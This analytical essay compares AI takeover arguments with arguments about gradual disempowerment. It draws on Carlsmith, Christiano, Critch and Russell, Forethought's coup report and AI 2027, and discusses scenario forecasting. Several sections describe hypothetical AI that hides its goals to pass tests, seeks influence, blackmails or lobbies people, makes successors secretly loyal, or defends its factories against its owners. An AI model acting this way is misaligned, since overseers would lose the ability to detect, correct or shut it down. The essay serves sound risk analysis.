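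But a misaligned AI, unlike chimpanzees, could use what people have already built. Carlsmith suggests that it could pay people to work for it, persuade or blackmail them, lobby for weaker oversight, or support politicians who suited it. It might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling services that people want. Copies of the same system might also coordinate better than any human organisation, and in a war they might have no "return address" at which an enemy could threaten to retaliate.

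People would have advantages too, because the world's infrastructure suits human bodies and scientific work often requires laboratories and experiments that faster thinking won't speed up. Christiano replies that the number of systems matters as well as their ability. He said in his second lecture that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems within four years, all better than the best humans at everything. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects such systems to be able to commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure. That would weaken the argument that an AI couldn't act without people to do physical tasks for it, but it depends on a four-year extrapolation and on people having built the robots.

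Institutions could also respond to early failures. If an AI stole money or seized part of a power grid, companies might recall products and governments might ban some systems. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe. He points out that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans, chiefly for ethical reasons.

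He also gives reasons why corrections might fail. Safety measures may be expensive or reduce performance, so careful companies may lose business to careless ones. A misaligned system may wait to act until some other crisis has weakened its opponents, so its good record before then would be weak evidence that it is safe. And AI may improve so quickly that people have no time to learn from one failure before the next.

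Yudkowsky replies in *a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky* that people would have to solve an unprecedented scientific and engineering problem "on the first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that escaped control and killed everyone.

The two positions differ on how much people can learn from weaker systems. If a system that can steal a million dollars fails for the same reasons as one that could overthrow a government, developers will get many tries before the critical one. But lessons from the weaker system may not apply to the stronger one if only the stronger one can recognise every test. The length of time between the two systems also matters.

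### AI that speeds up AI research

That interval could be very short if AI takes over the research that improves AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026), published on 28 September 2026, examines this version of Good's intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors, who signed in a personal capacity, include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of researchers now develop the most advanced models. Companies can run many copies of an AI at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these AIs could build better successors.

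Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that this could compress years of progress into months or less. It also reports that some models suggest progress could become ten times as fast within 18 months of full automation, so a year's progress at the current rate would take about five weeks.

The process would speed up or slow down depending on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company needs twelve months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of its research. If every generation is equally hard to develop, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks. If each is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes twelve months. If each is three times as hard, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows even though AI does more of the work. Any step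 that AI can't shorten also sets a minimum time for each generation. If a training run always takes three months, no generation can take less.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper acknowledges obstacles, including limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns to research. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome the last two. Another obstacle, suggested by Salib, is that an AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, since it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. But this might not slow progress much while humans give the orders and the AI is willing to follow them.

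The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

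Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is itself very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. If that had been true of the whole company, a year's progress would have taken a month. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of the work lies outside any one person's tasks.

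The index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months but had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't judge it themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger.

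A doubling in speed could be the start of an explosion or only a temporary boost. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because each side interprets the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works. METR's findings strengthen the case that people could have little time to correct mistakes, but they are not evidence about what goals the resulting systems would have.

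### Developers' own assessments

Anthropic had already reported some acceleration in its system cards, the testing and safety documents it publishes with new models. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its research. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

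Some people who work on AI safety for these companies also give probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, estimated that month a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports these figures. By November, Christiano thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

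Christiano says no quantitative model supports these numbers and that any figure expresses a subjective opinion. His estimates rose quickly in response to new evidence, including METR's report and a sudden advance in AI's ability to do mathematics. This is reasonable, but it means the figures can't count as evidence in addition to the report. People inside the companies may know things that outsiders don't, but some may have taken their jobs because they already worried about AI.

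The estimates are better evidence for the premise that people will continue despite warnings. Hubinger gave his figure while working for a company that builds the systems he fears. Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down in the same weeks that METR was finding that his company had sped up. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive rejected his call, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, so the warnings had some effect on what companies said.

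Companies may have reasons to continue even if they believe the warnings. Christiano worries that a company that paused to make a powerful model safe could not prevent someone from stealing it. The thief might be a rival government with fewer scruples, and the company would then face pressure to resume before it had fixed anything.

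## Cases where the two arguments combine

A takeover argument needs an explanation of how a misaligned system could get enough power to defeat everyone who opposes it. A societal-function argument needs an explanation of why people couldn't take back the power they had given away. Each argument can supply the explanation the other needs, because institutions can hand power to systems with goals of their own, and those systems can keep it. In other cases, most people lose control even though the systems obey their owners perfectly.

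### Measured goals and hidden goals

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* combines the two arguments. It assumes that companies and governments already use AI widely, and describes two problems that could follow. Neither fits the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity.

In one case, AI makes measurable goals much easier to achieve than other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Similarly, police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and companies can measure profit more easily than benefit to customers.

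Suppose the bank gets 400 complaints a month and tells its obedient lender to reduce them. People complain less when the refusal letter comes with a very long appeal form, so the system attaches one, and complaints fall to 40. The board sees a huge improvement, but the bank is refusing the same people as before. Someone could notice this and measure appeals too, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for people to design the repairs themselves, so they use AI for that too and judge its work by another measurement. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

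So far this closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Christiano's other problem involves systems that want influence for themselves. Such a system has good reason to score well in training, so training would tend to preserve it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried because many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals fits what was intended. But training changes systems a little at a time, so it might give them roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

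If systems like this did appear, they would be hard to remove. When a developer gives more authority to systems that seem trustworthy, untrustworthy systems have a reason to seem trustworthy too. People could use AI to detect them, but that AI may have the same fault.

For years, the influence-seeking systems would run banks, factories and police forces well, because that is how they gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack strikes when society could no longer recover if its automated systems failed together. The systems now have less to gain from cooperating with existing institutions than from securing a position in whatever replaces them. Some stop doing their jobs, which makes the crisis worse, and more of them fail. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their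 response depends on the same machines.

The danger depends on whether the systems fail together. Suppose the bank, its auditor and its regulator each use a system that misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three systems miss only one fraud in a thousand. If they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, one fraud in ten gets past all three, and adding a fourth copy of the model wouldn't help.

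Kasirzadeh's scenario explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent. Christiano's account adds a reason. After the collapse he describes, people would have to rebuild among influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. The takeover argument is also stronger if a government has already put a misaligned system in charge of an army, because the system wouldn't have to raise one.

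However, the systems with the most influence would also lose the most from a collapse, since they need electricity and computer chips. They might work hard to prevent one, or restrain any system that tried to start one. This makes the quiet version more plausible than the violent one.

Readers have often taken the essay as a gentle alternative to stories about robot armies. The researcher Carl Shulman said in the comments that its wording encouraged this mistake, and that AI would end up controlling military force that people could not overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second problem. He also said that the slow decline might be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. That would leave very little time to reform a police force or retrain loan officers. His median expectation at the time, however, was that people would solve alignment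 well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The production web

Companies might also cause a disaster while pursuing ordinary commercial aims. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists, tell such a story in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms that AI could do to whole societies. Their "production web" develops in roughly six steps:

1. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly, and one company develops a related program that can upgrade the software.
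2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Goods become cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.
3. Automated companies make deals faster, so they tend to trade with one another. Companies that insist on keeping people either close or give in.
4. Mining, construction, power and freight companies join with robotic factories to supply everything the group needs. The group can now operate without buying anything from outside.
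5. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies leave few records that a person could understand. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
6. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. Their production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but people rely on them for basic needs and can't simply shut them down.

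In the best ending, people organise a shutdown and suffer decades of hardship, possibly including famine. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants lose the ability to digest anything else and spend their lives protecting the tree.

The taxonomy sorts harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant it. Most of its six types begin with someone who created the technology. The effects may be larger or worse than the creators expected, the creators may not care about the harm, or someone may use the technology as a weapon. Critch and Russell put the production web and the 2010 flash crash in a separate type, "diffusion of responsibility", where no person or institution is mainly responsible.

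A smaller story of the same type shows how this can happen even if the software works. Employers use a free program to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the program too, so they investigate unemployed people more often and arrest more of them. Those arrests then feed into later predictions. A more accurate program would not break this cycle, because the predictions help cause the arrests they predict.

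The production web is less clearly a case of software doing what its owners want. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human executives. But they still have shareholders, who want houses, food and holidays. If the companies served them, they would keep sending goods out of the web. For people to lose everything, the shareholders must either lose the power to demand these goods or be content with rising share prices while the water runs out. Christiano's essay suggests one way this could happen. Investors in increasingly profitable companies try to use their money to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

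The ending raises a similar problem. In the worst case, Critch and Russell imagine a military conflict between humanity and the automated companies. An obedient company would not fight its board. It might keep operating because every board wanted some other company to shut down first, but that would be a failure of cooperation between people. If the company defended its factories against its owners, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. The most violent ending therefore seems to require software that disobeys, unlike the first four steps.

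Critch and Russell doubt that auditing one company at a time would be enough, because any single company may be unable to notice the pattern. They want one or more institutions to monitor how computer systems interact worldwide and to check whether people could still shut those systems down or redirect them. Such an institution would be a good defence against a production web, but it would also be tempting to seize.

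### Coups with loyal AI

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, is about people who use AI to seize power. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. If AI were better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, a ruler with enough of it would need far fewer people. The report identifies three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

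**Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could push for military AI that puts his or her orders above the law. Armies would be cautious about autonomous weapons, but rivalry with other countries might push them to adopt the weapons quickly. After a coup, workers' strikes would have as little effect as in the tax example, and AI could replace the people who had helped the ruler.

**Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors secretly loyal to him too, and an army might eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI that hides its goals until it has a chance to act on them. Tests might not catch a more sophisticated version if the company's technology were far ahead of the regulator's.

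A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then use these systems to design weapons, plan a coup or take control of robots that the army already owned. They might not need most of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could prevent other forces from intervening.

A coup carried out with obedient military AI fits the category of misuse better than AI takeover or gradual disempowerment. The AI has no goals of its own, and better obedience could even make the coup easier, since the plotters need systems they can trust. Unlike gradual disempowerment, the coup is planned and could happen in a day. But calling it misuse leaves out much of the danger. A general with the same ambitions today would have to persuade thousands of soldiers, and the coup becomes easier because the army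 has already replaced them with AI. The danger is therefore partly structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

A secretly loyal system would look much like the scheming lender to an auditor, because both pass their tests while hiding an aim, though a person planted the aim in the secretly loyal system. Tom Davidson, introducing the report on LessWrong, therefore recommends some of the same defences against both kinds of system, including audits for hidden goals, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and security against insiders who tamper with training. He thinks the risk of a coup is about as important as the risk of AI takeover, and much more neglected. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards first.

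One commenter pointed out the awkward implication that, on some figures, people should hesitate to prevent coups. Suppose a human dictator would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and a coup would reliably prevent it, the coup reduces the expected loss from 20% to 10%.

A reply in the same discussion gives a good reason to doubt that coups would prevent AI takeovers. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with enormous power and can't easily ask other people to supervise it, because most of them oppose the coup. A misaligned system would therefore have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the system hands the power back, alignment was probably going well, and the chance of an AI takeover may have been nearer 2% than 20%. In that case, the coup replaces an expected loss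 of 2% with a loss of 10%.

It may even be unclear who has taken over. Misaligned systems might leave the new ruler in office for several years because foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a person. The systems would mostly follow his orders until they no longer needed him.

### What a combined assessment has to specify

These cases are hard to assess by studying either an AI model or an institution alone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki argue that an assessment often has to consider the whole arrangement of people, AI systems and organisations. Such an assessment should explain how the AI behaves, what it can access, who gives it authority, what infrastructure carries out its decisions, what incentives keep people using it, and what the people involved are trying to achieve.

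| | Systems that fail together | Production web | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour | Seeks influence while doing useful work | Pursues commercial aims | Obeys one person or a small group |
| Access | Banks, police systems and weapons | Company accounts, factories and robots | Weapons, government networks and AI research |
| Authority | Institutions delegate it gradually | Managers delegate it to save money | A leader misuses an office or seizes one |
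| Infrastructure | Many services depend on similar systems | Suppliers that also meet people's basic needs | Automated forces and large data centres |
| Incentives | Institutions reward measured results | Companies compete on speed and price | Rivalry speeds up adoption, and ambition does the rest |

Access and authority are easy to confuse. A lending system that can't alter a record can still recommend the change to an employee who can, and if the employee approves everything, the restriction achieves little. The Sienickis say a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to consider it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An employee who has the authority but only eight seconds per file can't provide much control.

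They also insist that evidence for one step in a disaster is not evidence for the rest. A model that deceives its testers might have no access to anything important, and an army that automates its weapons might use reliable software. Anyone who combines the two facts has to show that such an army could end up using such a model.

Their paper gives a formula that can help people avoid counting the same risk twice. The probability of an existential catastrophe is

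p(C) × (1 − Q) + p(G)

where p(C) is the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent ruin if that happens. The last term, p(G), is the probability that people reach an existential catastrophe without any such disaster, for example by losing their influence gradually. If p(C) is 10%, Q is 80% and p(G) is 3%, the total is 2% + 3%, or 5%. These figures are only an illustration, and the Sienickis don't estimate any of them.

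Adding a published estimate for takeover to one for institutional failure would count Christiano's correlated collapse twice if both estimates included it. The formula avoids this because it concerns whether a large disaster occurred, whatever caused it. It doesn't make the numbers any easier to find, and its list of things to specify is broad enough to apply to almost any technology. The formula is mainly useful for showing which step someone has left out.

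### If one problem were solved

If the two arguments described the same danger, solving either problem would remove it. To test this, we can say that alignment is solved when every AI system reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, and that institutions work well when power remains divided and people can inspect, challenge and stop the uses of AI that affect them.

| | Institutions work well | Institutions work badly |
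|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is solved** | Mistakes that people freely choose and can't reverse | Coups with loyal AI, gradual disempowerment, and a production web if owners cannot agree to stop it |
| **Alignment is not solved** | A takeover that begins inside an AI company before anyone outside can respond | Misaligned systems use the power that institutions gave them, and the other dangers in the table remain possible |

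Broader definitions would make the table useless. The top row would contain no catastrophes if "aligned" meant that AI always did what was best for humanity, and the left-hand column would contain none if "working well" meant preventing every disaster.

Under the narrower definitions, most people could still lose control in several ways even if alignment is solved. Shulman was more hopeful in his exchange with Christiano. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the manipulation that measured goals encourage. That may be right if the AI's owners want to undo it, but a president who has just used loyal AI to dissolve parliament would have little reason to.

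Good institutions are also not enough if alignment fails. They could refuse to put a suspicious system in charge of an army, which would remove the easiest route to a takeover. But a system might pass all its tests, or become dangerous before its developer offered it to anyone. Even good courts and newspapers could do little about a system they didn't know existed. Christiano accepted that if AI improved fast enough, the problems he described would arise inside an AI company and look more like the stereotype he had rejected.

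An example for the top-left box is harder to find. In reply to Christiano, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that groups of people might use their AIs to help them settle different parts of the universe, and that each might build a utopia that turned out to be terrible. Christiano regarded this as a separate problem from getting AI to do what people intend. People could also have this problem without AI, although they would take much longer to reach other parts of the universe.

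The two failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment remains unsolved and a 50% chance that institutions work badly. If the two are unrelated, both go wrong 20% of the time and both go right 30% of the time. But a company racing its rivals may both skip safety tests and resist outside inspectors. If such pressures raise the chance that both go wrong to 35% without changing the separate chances, the chance that both go right also rises, to 45%. The cases where the two arguments combine would then be much more likely than a failure of alignment alone, which would have a 5% chance.

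## What a detailed scenario adds to an argument and what it costs

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, Critch and Russell's production web, and the stories about the two banks are all scenarios. People use scenarios for at least four purposes, and a scenario that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

The story of the scheming lender could serve all four purposes. As an illustration, it shows how a system could gain power without anyone noticing. The bank's directors could use it as a rehearsal by pretending for an afternoon that the auditors have just found false figures, and seeing whether anyone knows who is allowed to replace the system. An analyst could use it as a test of consistency by working out what each person would know and want in each year. For example, if the system lends at low rates to so many useful friends, the bank should earn less than its competitors, and the analyst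 would have to explain why the directors never ask about it. Someone could also offer the story as a forecast and give it a probability.

A scenario needs to be likely only if it is meant as a forecast. A fire drill is useful even though there will almost certainly be no fire that day. But readers often mistake an illustration for a forecast, and writers sometimes encourage this because a story that might come true is more exciting than one that only explains a mechanism.

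### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation had to think about nuclear war without any example of one in which both sides had nuclear weapons. They wrote invented histories of how such a war might begin, and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points". Kahn thought that writing one forced an analyst to deal with details that are easy to avoid in an abstract argument. For example, an analyst who has assumed that a state will retaliate must decide, when writing a scenario, who gives the order if the capital has been destroyed.

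The oil company Shell used scenarios mainly for rehearsal. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, told managers that oil-exporting countries might soon find it in their interest to restrict production, and asked what Shell would do if the price jumped. In late 1973 Arab producers cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack credited the scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the shock. He was judging his own work, and we can't know how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

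Shell's planners usually presented several scenarios together without predicting which would happen. A manager who has to prepare for two incompatible futures is less likely to mistake either for a prediction.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. This is the conjunction rule, and it means that adding details to a forecast can make it less likely to come true but never more likely. For example, a bank's AI is at least as likely to deceive the auditors as it is to deceive them during a recession.

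Details can still make a forecast more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on this with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

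| Event in 1983 | Average estimate alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (added cause: an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption (added cause: a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario made the break in relations seem more than three times as likely, even though the second group was estimating the probability that both events would happen, not just one.

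No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them broke the rule. It also isn't clear which group was further from the truth. Poland's government had declared martial law seven months earlier, and an invasion was one of the more plausible ways relations might have collapsed. Forecasters in the first group may not have thought of it. If so, the story reminded the second group of a real possibility, and the first group should have given a higher figure. A detailed story about AI could likewise persuade people to believe in an unlikely sequence of events, or correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had pictured how the disaster could happen.

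### Ten steps and three routes

Suppose the scheming lender's rise to power takes ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing may finish the story almost certain that it will come true, even though it probably won't.

Suppose instead that people could lose control of lending by three independent routes. The AI system might scheme, it might obey while the bank's staff forget how to lend, or a director might make it secretly loyal to himself. Each has a 10% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one happens. A reader who considers the stories one at a time could reasonably call each unlikely and wrongly dismiss the overall danger.

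A vivid scenario can lead people to overestimate the chance of that exact story and underestimate the chance of its ending. Refuting one step of the scheming lender's story refutes only one of the three routes to that ending.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also produce a figure that is far too low. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (August 2015), the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives a total of about 2%, but Trump won. One surprise can't refute a 2% estimate, but the calculation keeps the odds at 50% throughout, even though a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought and deserves better odds at the fourth.

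Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who break an event into stages tend not to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages happened, rarely put any stage close to 100%, and forget other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's six premises could have the same problems, although he stated each probability assuming the earlier premises were true. That is the right procedure, but it is hard to follow because few people can imagine a world where seven surprising things have already happened and then judge the eighth as someone living there would.

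Links between steps can greatly change a story's overall chance. Suppose each step in the ten-step story has a 99% chance if the banking regulator is bad and an 81% chance if it is good. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely would give any single step a 90% chance. But the whole story has about a 90% chance under the bad regulator and a 12% chance under the good one, so its overall chance is 51%, not the 35% it would be if the steps were independent.

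Links between alternative routes have the opposite effect and lower the total chance. If the same bad regulator would allow all three ways of losing control, and a good one would prevent them all, the three might always happen together. The total chance would then be 10%, rather than the 27% it would be if they were independent. Adding up the chances of many scenarios exaggerates the danger if they all depend on the same failure.

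### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky also warned against learning about AI from stories, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was annoyed by discussions of AI that began with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. People knew the films were fiction, but still started from them and argued about how far reality would differ. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so an event's appearance in a film is no reason to think it likely. But seeing the event in a film makes it easier to remember, and people tend to judge things they can easily remember or imagine as more probable.

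This complaint is stronger than the remark that extinction scenarios resemble science fiction, because it explains how a resemblance could distort someone's judgement. It also applies to reassuring stories. Films about machine uprisings usually give the humans a chance to win, because the plot depends on it. Someone who has watched many such films may overestimate both the chance of a robot army and the chance of defeating it. Bostrom made a similar point in *Existential Risks* (2002), calling the problem "good-story bias" and asking when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning.

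Reassuring scenarios can also involve ordinary institutions rather than robots. Suppose a bank's AI makes a bad loan, an alert clerk notices, the regulator fines the bank, and every other bank becomes more careful. This could easily happen, and similar things have happened with other technologies. But the clerk is as imaginary as the scheming lender, and imagining her may relieve a reader without showing how many such clerks banks will employ.

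An invented story is evidence only if something outside it supports it, such as good data that its author used or predictions that later turn out to be right. A scenario with dates and numbers is therefore more useful as evidence than one without them, because it is easier to check, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be exactly right.

### How five authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has a superhuman programmer that works at 30 times human speed (dkalish, 2025, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*), and superintelligence follows later that year. In one ending, the AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In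 the other, people slow AI development and things go better.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending, and that they added the hopeful one afterwards to show how things could also go well from roughly the same starting point. They drew on trends, wargames, expert comments and experience working at OpenAI.

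This procedure tests consistency, because each period has to start from where the previous one ended. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that it had led him to expect people to be frightened by AI hacking before AI-assisted biological weapons, partly because hacking needs no laboratory and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also noticed that if everyone knew the United States would reach superintelligence three months before China, the Chinese government might consider attacking American data centres before that happened. A list of premises about "AI systems" and "people" wouldn't prompt anyone to ask what the country in second place would do. Both points could be right even if all the scenario's dates are wrong.

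The group also wanted the scenario to be a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote, though they acknowledged that it was one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague description is more likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were valuable even if each one was unlikely.

People took the forecast seriously partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had forecast well before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". His errors included predicting that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022, and that AI would beat people at the game Diplomacy three years later than it did. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. That is a good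 record, but people hear more about forecasts that succeed than about those that fail.

### The year in the title

The title misled many readers. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later. These beliefs are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 an 18% chance, 2028 a 14% chance, 2029 a 12% chance and 2030 a 10% chance, and spreads the other 46% thinly over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

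Kokotajlo had already moved his median for AGI, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. By August it was the end of 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Newspapers treated the later estimates as a retreat. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected superintelligence around 2034 and no longer gave a date for the destruction of humanity.

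The group never predicted, in the sense the headline suggests, that humanity would be destroyed by a particular date. But it had published a story in which that happened by mid-2030, and it had put a year in the title. A title that gave a probable range, such as 2027 to 2040, would have caused less confusion but attracted far fewer readers.

### Grading the scenario

The story contains numbers that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo did so in February 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The last row of the table comes from the AI Futures Project's earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

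| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Large US military contracts with AI companies | Late 2026 | Summer 2025 |

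The graders calculated the pace by comparing actual progress with the progress they had predicted. The best score on the software test was 72% when they made the forecast, and they had predicted a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that. Most of the scenario's descriptions were more accurate than this forecast. For example, AI agents appeared in 2025 and were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, as the scenario had described.

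The overall figure depends heavily on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75%. The graders thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and got the lower figure. They deserve credit for choosing the method that made them look worse.

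*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, and parts of the scenario were too vague to grade. One reader asked which company was meant to be in the lead, since different companies were ahead at different things. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This is a serious limitation because the scenario's two endings depend largely on whether its AI is aligned.

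In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and raised its estimate of real progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done particularly badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing what they counted. The difference affects any date predicted from the grade. An event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace, but only 27 months at 90%.

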